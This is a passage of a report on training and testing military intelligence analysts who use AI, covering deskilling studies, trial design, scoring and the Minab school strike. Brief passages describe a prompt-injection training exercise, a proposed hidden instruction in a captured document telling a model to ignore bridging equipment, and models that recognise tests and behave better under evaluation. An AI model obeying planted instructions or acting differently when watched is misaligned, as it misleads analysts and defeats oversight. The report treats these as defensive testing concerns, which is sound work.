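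Analysts have to know how particular tools fail, for instance that a search may return results even when nothing relevant exists. They also have to set tasks well. Asking "Is the brigade about to attack?" is likely to produce a confident paragraph. It is better for the analyst to specify the dates and sources to search, ask separately for the evidence for an attack, an exercise and a feint, and tell the model to report when it finds nothing. Analysts should also be able to check a source trail as a source checker does, and look for relevant reports that the draft left out.

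Stating uncertainty about a machine's output takes some arithmetic. In the earlier example, the detector searched 10,000 images, 100 of which showed a bridge-layer, and about 31 percent of its alerts were real. If only ten images had shown one, about 4 percent of the same detector's alerts would have been real. An analyst who does not know how common bridge-layers are should therefore write that software flagged one and nobody has confirmed it, rather than turn the detector's score into a probability.

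Analysts also need to know when to refuse a tool's output, for example when they cannot open its sources, when nobody has tested the tool on this kind of material, or when the deadline is too short to check the output as carefully as the consequences warrant. Trainees should practise refusing in front of a senior officer who wants the answer, because refusing will be hardest then.

### Which training methods have been tested?

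Most of the proposals are untested. In workshops for their 2024 report, SCSP and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute heard that US and Australian agencies had often introduced tools with only training, and too little of it, which left analysts with "tool fatigue". Participants wanted hands-on practice with customised systems, a safe place to experiment on unclassified networks, and rewards for units that try new methods. They also warned that managers may blame users for problems caused by a badly designed tool. If analysts need a course to find the photograph behind a claim, the agency should probably make the link to the photograph easier to use before it adds training.

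One US Army unit has built an AI model for trainees to trick. Lieutenant Tadeusz Sikorski describes it in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an issue of the magazine of the 780th Military Intelligence Brigade, a cyber unit. The small model had two tools and served as a target on a training range, where trainees could trigger an effect only if they used the word "please". The exercise taught the basics of prompt injection, which means wording a message so that a model does what its owner did not intend. Sikorski recommends small modules that each teach one technique, but does not report what the trainees learned. Analysts could study the same weakness from the defender's side. An instructor could add a hidden instruction to a captured document, telling the model to ignore bridging equipment, and let trainees see whether the model's summary changes.

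Staff colleges have also put mixed teams of officers and AI into wargames. The published accounts of these games do not compare players' results in later games, so it is unclear whether playing makes anyone better at working with AI. Barry and Wilcox, in their later article for the Modern War Institute, call for more experiments with mixed teams in exercises and wargames. Researchers have tested whether having people decide before they see the machine's answer reduces over-reliance, but they have not tested it as a way to train analysts.

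Phillips-Levine and colleagues would select people for skill with machines before training, using military entrance exams that test data interpretation and an understanding of machine logic. Riedl and Weidmann found that skill at working with AI is partly separate from skill at the task, which supports the idea, but no published study shows that such an exam picks better analysts.

Phillips-Levine and colleagues would also retrain people who keep overriding AI without cause and, if that fails, remove them from work that involves AI. Their example is a pilot in a US air-combat programme who disabled the AI before it could perform. An intelligence agency would first have to check whether the overrides were right, because an analyst who rejects 20 of 100 labels may be stubborn or may be the only one who has noticed that the detector fails in snow.

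The half-hour lesson on AI-generated images is the best-measured training for working intelligence analysts, although it was tested without an untrained comparison group. Stronger experiments exist outside intelligence. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 704 people practised fractions with an AI assistant and then took a test without it. Between problems, some participants saw how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning. The feedback roughly halved the odds that they asked for a complete answer and raised the odds of a correct test answer by half, enough to lift a score of 60 percent to 69 percent. Awarding more points for using less help had no detectable effect. An agency could easily give analysts the same feedback from its own logs.

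AI can also critique work that trainees do themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised empathic communication and an AI evaluated their attempts. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a very large effect for training. The CIA's planned software for comparing drafts with tradecraft standards could help junior analysts in the same way if they wrote the drafts themselves.

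### Do people lose skills when AI helps them?

*AI as Teammate* (2026), which concerns medical training, defines deskilling as the decay of an existing skill because AI has replaced the person's practice. Senior analysts might lose skills this way, and juniors might never acquire them. *How AI Is Reshaping GEOINT Career Pathways* (Bacastow, 2026) says that graduates entering imagery and mapping work have traditionally refined their skills and learned the tradecraft in entry-level jobs. A junior who has labelled thousands of photographs of a barracks knows what it normally looks like, and so notices when the fuel trucks have gone.

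Juniors also learn from corrections. Pfaff worries that AI will reduce their exchanges with mentors, and participants in the SCSP workshops expected it to reduce the number of managers who review each draft. Having fewer reviewers would save time, but it would also leave juniors with fewer people to explain why a paragraph is wrong.

#### Evidence from medicine

The evidence from doctors is mixed. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who looked for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that they found at least one in 28.4 percent of unassisted examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. The study only compared two periods, so a change in patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

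Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The less experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 percent of examinations before AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent afterwards. After adjusting for which doctor did each examination, the researchers found no significant difference between the first and last figures, although the mix of patients had also changed. The experienced doctors' rate barely changed, from 28.3 to 26.7 and then 27.2 percent, but the range of plausible results for them includes a fall to about 23 percent, so the trial cannot rule out a sizeable loss.

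The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may therefore be temporary. This would only partly reassure an intelligence cell, because its analysts will use AI every day until the network fails and then have to work without it immediately.

AI may also help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better than those who trained without it, though the study used past records of only six doctors.

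#### Evidence from programming and education

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an assistant based on GPT-4o. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks and scored about four points lower out of 27 on the quiz, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17 percent gap. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves.

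The results also varied with how people used the assistant.

| How developers used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
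| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to find or fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

These groups are tiny and the developers chose their own approach, so more able or curious people may simply have asked better questions. But trials in education had similar results. Fan summarises an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. An ordinary GPT-4 tutor raised their practice scores by 48 percent but lowered their later exam scores by 17 percent. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127 percent and did not detectably lower exam scores. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes, students with AI did better on a later unaided test, especially if they had used it to explain concepts. Fan concludes that the effect seems to depend on whether the person or the AI does the thinking,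 but that no trial has yet proved this.

People may also remember less of what AI wrote for them. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85 percent of students who worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code straight afterwards, compared with 48 percent of those who had used it. An analyst with the same problem would struggle to explain to a commander why their report used the word "likely".

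#### How far do these results carry over?

None of these experiments involved intelligence analysts. The developers' training lasted less than an hour, while analysts learn over years. Doctors can also have a growth tested in a laboratory much sooner than analysts can find out what an enemy general planned. Research on checking claims is closer to an analyst's work. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which AI made people more accurate while they used it, but over several weeks they became less accurate on new claims they judged immediately after using it.

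According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of a situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. Analysts depend almost entirely on such mental skills, so those who let AI do their thinking would probably lose some of their ability, but nobody knows how much.

An agency could test whether analysts lose skill as it introduces a new tool. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes giving a checking tool to teams in random order and measuring how well people work without it. The agency would also choose teams at random for extra practice, to test whether it prevents that loss. The CIA plans to introduce its AI coworkers over two years, which would be long enough for such a trial.

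### Will the freed time go into harder analysis?

Many officers expect AI to improve analysts' skills by sparing them dull work. Keenan argues that it can free senior analysts from sorting large volumes of reports to concentrate on interpretation and strategy. Phillips-Levine and colleagues similarly expect people to direct the work instead of doing repetitive tasks. This view has some merit. If analysts spent 97 percent of their time assembling data before Maven, as Cukor estimated, even a small reduction would give them much more time to think. Junior analysts also learn little new from each additional photograph once they have studied thousands.

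But Keenan describes senior analysts, who have already learned from the routine work. Managers may also use the saved time to demand more reports, and no published study has measured what analysts do with it. The argument is strongest if an agency sets aside some of those hours for training.

Agencies also have to keep recruiting. Suppose an intelligence section needs 20 senior analysts, who each stay for ten years, and one junior in three becomes senior. The section must then recruit six juniors a year. If AI does most of the junior work and the section recruits only two a year, it will eventually have about seven senior analysts, but the shortage will take years to appear.

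The business school IMD reports that companies have not yet settled on a way to train juniors when AI does much of their work, and that IBM plans to triple its graduate hiring in 2026 to avoid a later shortage of managers. IAPA's *Don't Delete Your Training Data* describes a proposal by Google DeepMind researchers that AI systems should send some tasks to junior staff so that they keep learning. In an intelligence cell, the task-setter could give a junior one in every twenty batches of reports to sort by hand, then compare the result with the software's.

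### An illustrative training sequence

The sequence below combines the more promising methods. The lengths are guesses, and an agency would have to adjust them.

| Stage | What the trainee does | When the trainee moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided work, eight weeks | Sorts reports, grades sources, labels images and writes estimates by hand | The work meets the usual standard for a new analyst |
| Assisted work with planted errors, six weeks | Writes an estimate, then corrects an AI draft that contains known errors | The trainee finds most serious errors and leaves correct statements alone |
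| Supervising agents, six weeks | Sets tasks for several agents, chooses what to check, and releases or refuses drafts | The trainee can trace any important claim to its source and defend each refusal |
| Unaided checks, one day a month from then on | Works on a new case with the AI switched off | The checks continue throughout the analyst's career |

Instructors can use old cases in the first stage, so that trainees learn within hours whether they were right. In later stages, instructors need invented or still-secret cases, because a language model's training data may include how a famous crisis ended. In the second stage, trainees should also see how often they asked the AI for a complete answer, as in the experiment by Maier and colleagues.

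The monthly check is necessary because neither an analyst's daily output with AI nor their own opinion would be a safe guide to their skill without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), among the 97 people who had used an assistant, those who did better with it tended to do worse alone. The 97 also rated their unaided success more highly than did people who had never had the assistant.

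When analysts train without AI, someone has to make sure they don't use it. In an early pilot for Shen and Tamkin's trial, 35 percent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings.

The checks would reduce output only slightly. If AI doubles an analyst's output, one unaided day in a month of 20 working days lowers the month's total by 2.5 percent. A fall from eight correct answers out of ten to seven means almost nothing for one analyst. Across 30 analysts, however, a fall from 80 to 70 percent would be hard to put down to chance, and the agency could respond by giving the whole group more practice. It should keep individual scores out of promotion decisions, or analysts will have a good reason to use the AI during the checks.

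## How should a team be tested?

An agency needs to score its analysts without the AI, the AI without the analysts, and the two working together. The joint score cannot be calculated from the other two.

Developers often test the model alone because doing so is quick and cheap, but the results can mislead. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, that matched human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. It was unusable because of how and where the clinics worked, which researchers discovered only in the field. CNAS (2025) similarly warns that technical measures of military AI may not reflect how well it performs in operations.

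In an intelligence cell, a model that is right 90 percent of the time might put its answer in a draft too long to read before the deadline. Another model that is right 80 percent of the time might link its claims to their sources so clearly that analysts correct half of its errors. The team using the second model would then be right 90 percent of the time, as long as the analysts didn't change any correct answers.

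### Three groups and one set of questions

The three groups should answer the same questions from the same reports within the same time limit. Suppose analysts alone get 70 percent right, the AI alone 80 percent and the team 78 percent. Without the AI-only group, the trial would show a gain of eight points and the testers would probably recommend adopting the team, although the AI alone would have given the commander more correct answers. The National Academies committee expects an effective team to produce synergy.

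Testers should randomly assign some analysts to use the AI and have the others keep their current tools. Nitzl and colleagues switched off the AI functions in one group's copy of the program, so that the benefit of a clearer screen would not be mistaken for a benefit of AI. They also required a source for each answer, so that soldiers could not score by guessing or answering from memory. Testers should shuffle the questions for each analyst, so that the same questions don't always come last, when time may be short.

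For the AI-only group, testers must fix the instructions in advance and must not pick the best of several answers. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so testers should run each question several times and average the scores. They still need plenty of questions. If the AI gets 16 of 20 right, its accuracy on questions of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 percent, and running the same 20 a hundred times will hardly narrow that range.

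Analysts also need practice before anyone scores them. In an experiment reported in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022), online participants sorted bullets from empty casings and could leave each choice to an automated helper. Their use of the helper settled after about 15 tasks on average, though for 12 percent it never did. Twenty practice tasks with feedback is therefore a reasonable minimum, and a complicated tool will need more.

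Testers can get a fourth result with almost no extra work by averaging the probabilities that the unaided analysts and the AI gave separately. If that average beats the team, the cell would do better to average independent estimates than to have analysts work from the AI's draft.

### Who knows the right answer?

Testers can draw questions from old cases, where the outcome is known, such as whether a brigade attacked. But a language model may have learned the outcome in training. Testers can check by asking the question without the documents. If the model still answers correctly, it probably learned the outcome in training. Changing the names and dates may not help, since the sequence of events can still identify the case. Unpublished secret cases are safer, as are events that took place after the model's training ended, provided it cannot search the internet for them.

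Old cases also tend to be ones that ended in war, because historians write more about wars than about mobilisations that came to nothing. If eight of ten test cases end in an attack, a team that always predicts an attack will score 80 percent. The test set should therefore include plenty of mobilisations that were only exercises or bluffs.

The writer of an invented scenario knows the truth and can hide a feint in the evidence. But the scenario reflects the writer's idea of how an enemy behaves, and it is often too tidy, with every report included for a reason. It is better to have a live player act as the enemy general and write down each decision before the analysts see any sign of it. These written decisions become the answer key. The testers should also add many irrelevant reports.

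Expert panels are useful when a question has no recorded answer, such as how strong the evidence for a feint was on a given day. In the German experiment, the experts' answers set the maximum score, so a soldier who spotted something they had missed could earn little credit for it. A panel is therefore a poor judge of a team that may outperform it. Panel members should answer separately before they confer, and testers should drop any question on which the panel splits four to three.

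Forecasts about real events avoid most of these problems because nobody knows the answer when the team makes its forecast, but testers have to wait for the outcome. Warnings pose a particular problem because they can change the outcome. If the team predicts an attack, the commander may move the reserve to the river, and the enemy may then call the attack off. The forecast would look wrong even though it was useful. Testers can reduce this problem by asking about smaller events that the commander's response is unlikely to change, such as whether a second fuel depot will appear by Friday.

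### What should the test measure?

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, suits questions with a definite answer. For some of these questions the correct answer should be "none", as with the trick questions in the German experiment.

The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts. Testers count an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, subtract the stated probability, and square the result. An analyst who gave an attack an 80 percent chance scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it happened and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it did not. The analyst's Brier score is the average over all forecasts, and lower is better. An analyst who is always certain and right scores 0, and one who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

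Suppose ten brigades mass beside rivers and three of them attack. Two analysts forecast all ten cases.

| | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 30% for all ten | 80% for four brigades, 10% for the other six |
| What happened | Three of the ten attacked | Three of the four attacked, and none of the six |
| Sum of squared errors | 3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09 = 2.10 | 3 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64 + 6 × 0.01 = 0.82 |
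| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.082 |

The first analyst is perfectly calibrated, since 30 percent of the brigades attacked, but cannot tell the commander which ones to worry about. The second is slightly miscalibrated but far more useful. Because the Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell likely attackers from unlikely ones, testers should also compare stated probabilities with outcomes directly, as in the table's second row. This comparison requires many forecasts, because even a perfectly calibrated analyst who makes ten forecasts at 80 percent has about a 12 percent chance of seeing six or fewer come true.

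Measurements of time should include the work that the AI creates for other people. If analysts finish a paper 20 minutes sooner with AI but a reviewer spends 30 minutes more correcting it, the cell has lost ten minutes. The National Academies committee suggests dividing the time needed to resolve an uncertainty by the time available, and wants the result well below one. A team that takes 50 minutes to confirm a bridge-layer when the commander must decide within an hour has a ratio of 0.83, which leaves only ten minutes for delays.

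Two raters who do not know which group wrote a paper can score its sourcing. For each important claim, they check whether the cited report exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the paper separates evidence from judgement, as Directive 203 requires. All the papers should first have the same layout, because the style of an AI draft may show the raters which group wrote it.

#### Reliance, workload and trust

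Testers can measure reliance directly by planting errors in the machine's output. The wrong-acceptance rate is the share of planted errors that analysts leave in. The wrong-override rate is the share of the machine's correct answers that they change to wrong ones. Testers need both rates, because an analyst who rejects every answer would have a wrong-acceptance rate of zero.

Suppose analysts review 360 answers, 72 of which contain a planted error. They accept 18 of the errors, a wrong-acceptance rate of 25 percent. They catch the other 54, correcting 48 and replacing six with new mistakes. They also spoil 23 of the 288 correct answers, or 8 percent. Although these analysts catch three-quarters of the errors, by the override formula they would slightly lower the accuracy of answers from a machine that is right 90 percent of the time.

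Planted errors belong in a separate session. If testers put them in the main trial, the team would work with a worse AI than the one in the AI-only group, and the test for synergy would be unfair.

Workload matters because a team may score well at a pace it cannot sustain. Testers usually measure workload with a questionnaire such as NASA's Task Load Index, which asks people to rate mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration.

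Questionnaires are less reliable as a measure of trust. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research organisation that works for the Pentagon's operational test office, developed a scale called TOAST. Users rate nine statements from 1 to 7, four about understanding, such as "I understand the system's limitations", and five about performance. Porter and Fealing of IDA gave the scale to 294 people using a helper that was right either 90 or 60 percent of the time. Scores fell after people had used the less accurate helper for single tasks and held steady for those with the more accurate one, so the scale responds to quality.

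Participants could then hand over tasks to the helper in blocks of four, with penalties of 1 to 100 points for errors. Their final trust scores had no detectable relation to how sharply they switched to manual work as the penalties rose (a correlation of −0.03, where 0 means none). That measure can't distinguish someone who always used the helper from someone who never did, so the experiment leaves open whether the trust scale can predict how much people rely on a tool. A cell could use the scale to find analysts who feel they don't understand the software, but should measure reliance by observing what analysts do.

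#### When the tool fails or an enemy deceives it

Testers should cut the network partway through some of the cases. They can then measure how long the analysts take to get back to a usable picture (researchers call this out-of-the-loop recovery time) and how accurate their work is in the following hour. Testers can also simulate a less obvious failure, in which the software keeps running but stops receiving one type of report, mainly to see whether anyone notices.

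Tests of how a team handles deception should let an opposing player choose which reports to fake and where to place them. The deceptive questions should be scored separately, because a respectable overall score can hide a serious weakness. If a tenth of the questions are deceptive, a team that gets 85 percent of the ordinary ones right and 40 percent of the deceptive ones still scores 80.5 percent overall.

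### How many judgements are enough?

Suppose analysts are right 70 percent of the time alone and 80 percent with AI. By convention, a trial should have at most a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference that does not exist (the significance level) and at least an 80 percent chance of finding one that does (the power). The values 1.96 and 0.84 in this formula correspond to those two choices:

judgements per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)² = 7.84 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 290

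The 290 judgements must be independent, and 20 answers from one analyst are not, because a good analyst will get most of them right and a weak one will not. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the number of judgements by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The m is the number of answers per analyst, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, describes how alike one analyst's results are, from 0 (no more alike than different analysts' results) to 1 (identical). With 20 answers each and a ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9.

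| True accuracy without and with AI | Independent judgements per group | Judgements per group at 20 per analyst | Analysts per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | About 80 | About 230 | 12 |
| 70% and 80% | About 290 | About 840 | 43 |
| 75% and 80% | About 1,090 | About 3,160 | 159 |

More questions per analyst help only up to a point. With the same ρ, a trial comparing 70 with 80 percent needs at least 29 analysts in each group, even if each answers hundreds of questions.

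Few agencies can spare 86 analysts. Fewer are needed if each analyst works both with and without AI, on different questions and in random order, so that differences in ability between analysts cancel out. Detecting the ten-point gap then takes about 260 judgements under each condition, or 27 analysts answering ten questions each way. This assumes that the AI helps everyone about equally and that using it does not change how people tackle later questions without it.

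Testers should also choose one main measure before they start. If they check ten unrelated measures and the AI affects none of them, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will show a statistically significant effect at the 5 percent level.

### What do official rules require?

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) requires projects to set performance targets for the conditions in which people will use the AI, and to show that the AI meets them with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. Projects must test the AI across the whole range of conditions it was designed for, including its edges, and show that it behaves safely outside that range. They must also keep the data for training, testing and final verification separate. For a vehicle detector, this would mean testing with photographs that its developers had never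 used, showing vehicles in snow, in darkness and under camouflage.

Users must take part in testing, and projects must analyse how they divide functions between people and AI, so that people remain accountable for the results. The ministry admits many of the supporting tools are still in development and calls the rules an "aiming point".

Where AI supplements or replaces an existing method, the ministry suggests that it may be appropriate to show performance "at least equivalent" to that of the old method. For an intelligence cell, the old method is analysts working alone, so a team could meet this standard and still do worse than the AI by itself. Proving equivalence also requires a large trial, because a small one that finds no difference may have missed a real one. If both methods are 80 percent accurate, it takes about 1,000 independent judgements per group to show that the new one is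 no more than five percentage points less accurate.

The Pentagon divides testing into developmental tests, which take place while engineers are still building a system, and operational tests, which come as it matures. The Pentagon's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises government teams on planning and running developmental tests. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the department's policy, responsibilities and procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

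The National Academies committee argued in 2022 that this staged approach works for software that always behaves the same way, but not for AI that developers keep updating. It called for tests of an AI system's blind spots, the conditions in which it fails unexpectedly, and of how people cope with them. It also warned that training can never replace proper design and testing.

Units may have to do much of this testing themselves. The Pentagon's operational test office lost many of its staff in a 2025 reorganisation. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

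### Retesting after updates and monitoring in use

A model update can make a team worse even if it makes the model better. Suppose an old detector often missed bridge-layers in snow, and analysts learned to check every snowy photograph themselves. The new version handles snow but misses vehicles in deep shadow. Until somebody tells them about the change, the analysts will keep checking the snowy photographs instead of the ones with deep shadow.

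The British rules require tests of old abilities as well as new ones after an update, and users must take part. The National Academies committee wants user tests before each software update, particularly when the update changes what people see or how the system behaves. The simplest retest runs the old and new versions on the same cases. If the new version corrects 14 old errors in 200 cases but makes ten new ones, its accuracy rises by two percentage points, but the analysts need to know about the ten new errors. A supplier may also change a model that it hosts without telling the cell. Asking the model the same 20 questions every morning would reveal a large change.

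Performance can fall even without an update if the relation between the data and the right answer shifts, for instance when an enemy paints its fuel trucks to look like ambulances. Engineers call this shift concept drift. In 2022, the National Academies committee found that the Pentagon had no system for periodically checking for it. The committee recommended a permanent AI maintenance workforce and a log where users record every strange or wrong output.

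The British rules require the project to monitor both the AI's performance and the conditions in which it works. Monitoring the conditions is easier because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Each week, a cell can count how many of its photographs show snow or how many of its intercepts are in a new dialect, and compare the totals with the test material.

Monitoring accuracy takes longer. Suppose the cell fully checks 20 reports a week and normally finds serious errors in 5 percent of them, or four every four weeks. Nine or more would occur by chance in only about one four-week period in 50, so nine is a sensible threshold for an alarm. But if the true error rate doubles to 10 percent, the alarm will sound in only about four periods out of ten, and the cell could easily go two or three months without noticing. Checking more reports would shorten the delay, and so would giving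 extra weight to the types of report where an error does most harm.

The National Academies committee also proposes an "over-promise rate", the share of relevant tasks in which the AI falls short of what people were led to expect. If a supplier says its tool can summarise intercepts in four languages and the tool falls short in 30 of 200 tasks, the rate is 15 percent. The supplier can lower the rate by improving the tool or by promising less, and either would help analysts know when to rely on the tool.

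### Models that can tell they are being tested

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If a language model cites its sources more carefully or admits ignorance more readily when the material looks like a test, its score will overstate how well it works in real use. Invented scenarios make this more likely because fictional countries and neat sets of documents are easy to recognise as signs of a test.

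Testers can measure part of the effect by running the same tasks in two versions, one with "exercise" in the heading and one that looks like routine traffic. Suppose that in 95 percent of the labelled tasks, but only 80 percent of the unlabelled ones, an agent opens the original report before citing it. The labelled tasks then overstate how often the agent checks its sources, and 80 percent is the better guide. Finding no difference is only mildly reassuring, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests. It may do so without mentioning a test in its written reasoning.

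The best protection is to collect some of the evidence during normal work. Test items should arrive through the usual accounts, in the usual format and at the usual hours, and auditors should compare the software's logs from the trial with its logs from ordinary days. This gives a fairer picture of the analysts too, because people also behave differently when they know someone is scoring them.

### A test plan for one brigade

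The intelligence cell of the fictional Heron Brigade has 12 analysts and wants to know whether to adopt an AI agent that searches reports and drafts short estimates. The test plan takes each analyst about two and a half working days, plus a few minutes a week for forecasts. The thresholds are examples, and the commander should set the actual ones before seeing any results.

The main trial produces 288 judgements under each condition. That is enough to detect a ten-point gap between conditions about four times in five, but the trial would probably miss a five-point gap. Because only 12 analysts take part, the result will apply to them and not to analysts in general. Writing the 96 questions is the largest expense, so several brigades might share the work.

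| Part of the test | What the cell does |
|---|---|
| Control of the test | Someone outside both the cell and the supplier holds the answers and does the scoring |
| Questions | Testers write 96 short questions, each with its own packet of reports, from unpublished cases and games against a live opponent. At least half of the attack questions end without an attack, and ten questions have the answer "none" |
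| Practice | Each analyst does 20 tasks with the AI and sees the correct answers |
| Main trial | Over four two-hour sessions, each analyst answers 48 questions in random order, 24 with AI and 24 without, with ten minutes for each |
| AI alone | The AI answers all 96 questions five times, with fixed instructions and the same time limit |
| Main measure | Testers compare the shares of correct answers |
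| Other measures | Testers record Brier scores, staff minutes, the share of claims that the cited reports support, and workload |
| Planted errors | In two separate sessions, each analyst reviews 30 AI answers, six of which contain a planted error |
| Failure and deception | In one half-day exercise, testers cut the network without warning and an opponent plants the same false story with three sources |
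| Forecasts | Each week, the analysts and the AI separately give probabilities for five real events that will resolve within a month. After six months, testers score about 130 events |
| Decision | The cell adopts the AI for routine estimates if the team clearly beats the analysts alone. If the AI alone beats the team, the cell changes how analysts check its answers and repeats the trial. The cell keeps AI drafts out of attack warnings if analysts miss more than a quarter of the planted errors |
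| After each model update | The AI answers the 96 questions again overnight, and three analysts try the new version for two hours before the cell adopts it |
| In use | Reviewers fully check 20 reports a week, some of them chosen at random. The cell stops using the AI for any type of report that causes alarm, and for all reports if reviewers find nine serious errors in four weeks |

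## Who is responsible for the judgement?

A team can do well in every test and still leave it unclear who is responsible for a mistake. Responsibility depends partly on what the team's assessment is for. Some assessments inform a commander of what is probably true, for example that a building near the river belongs to the armoured brigade. Directive 203 governs these. When an assessment nominates the building as a target, the law of armed conflict adds a duty to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military.

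A fast chain can turn the first kind into the second without anyone deciding it should. Suppose an analyst labels the building "military" in a database. Years later, a staff officer copies its coordinates onto a list of possible targets, software ranks the list and matches a missile to each entry, and a commander approves them in batches. Each person can reasonably assume that someone earlier checked whether the building was still military. The Maven workflow that CSIS describes runs from detection to strike order on a single system, which leaves few natural pauses in which to check.

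Written assessments can cause the same problem. Walker (2026), in *AI-Generated "Intel" Nearly Sparked US War With China*, relays a report about an analysis that a person wrote using false claims from an AI model. The account is second-hand, so the title's claim that this nearly caused a war deserves caution. But a human author's name on an assessment suggests to readers that a person has checked its facts.

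### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab during morning lessons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

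Public evidence establishes much of what happened. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, an early legal analysis, explains that the school building was once part of a neighbouring Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base. Satellite images show that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the school and the base, and the school gained three public entrances and a painted sports field. Video from the day of the strike shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Israel denied any role, and two Israeli officials told The Washington Post (2026) that nobody had discussed this target with their military beforehand.

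The explanation for the error comes from unnamed officials. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports that Central Command set the coordinates using old information from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). In July, three sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency", according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

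*知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (Yuan, 2026), a summary of CNN's July report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that both US target databases marked the Iranian entries as needing an update before use. Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, so analysts first updated those that most threatened US forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. They had not updated the school's entry, which was a lower priority. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) gives a similar account but also relies on CNN, so an analyst would count all of this as one report based on three people.

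AI's role is less clear. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officers and others blamed the people who build target lists. But *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials credited Maven with identifying top-priority targets in the campaign, and *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site. These accounts are compatible, because software that used the old label could recommend the site without having made the original mistake. Just Security warns that the software could also make the label look better supported than it was.

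Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). By November the company's marketing emphasised civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026). The New York Times reported that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Palantir has an obvious interest in denying fault, and Amodei's answer shows how little a supplier may know about how its model is used on secret networks.

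The Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November, O'Connor reports. Members of Congress say that an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April, and they demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). President Trump had at first blamed Iran. That month he said that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but that he doubted a report could be conclusive.

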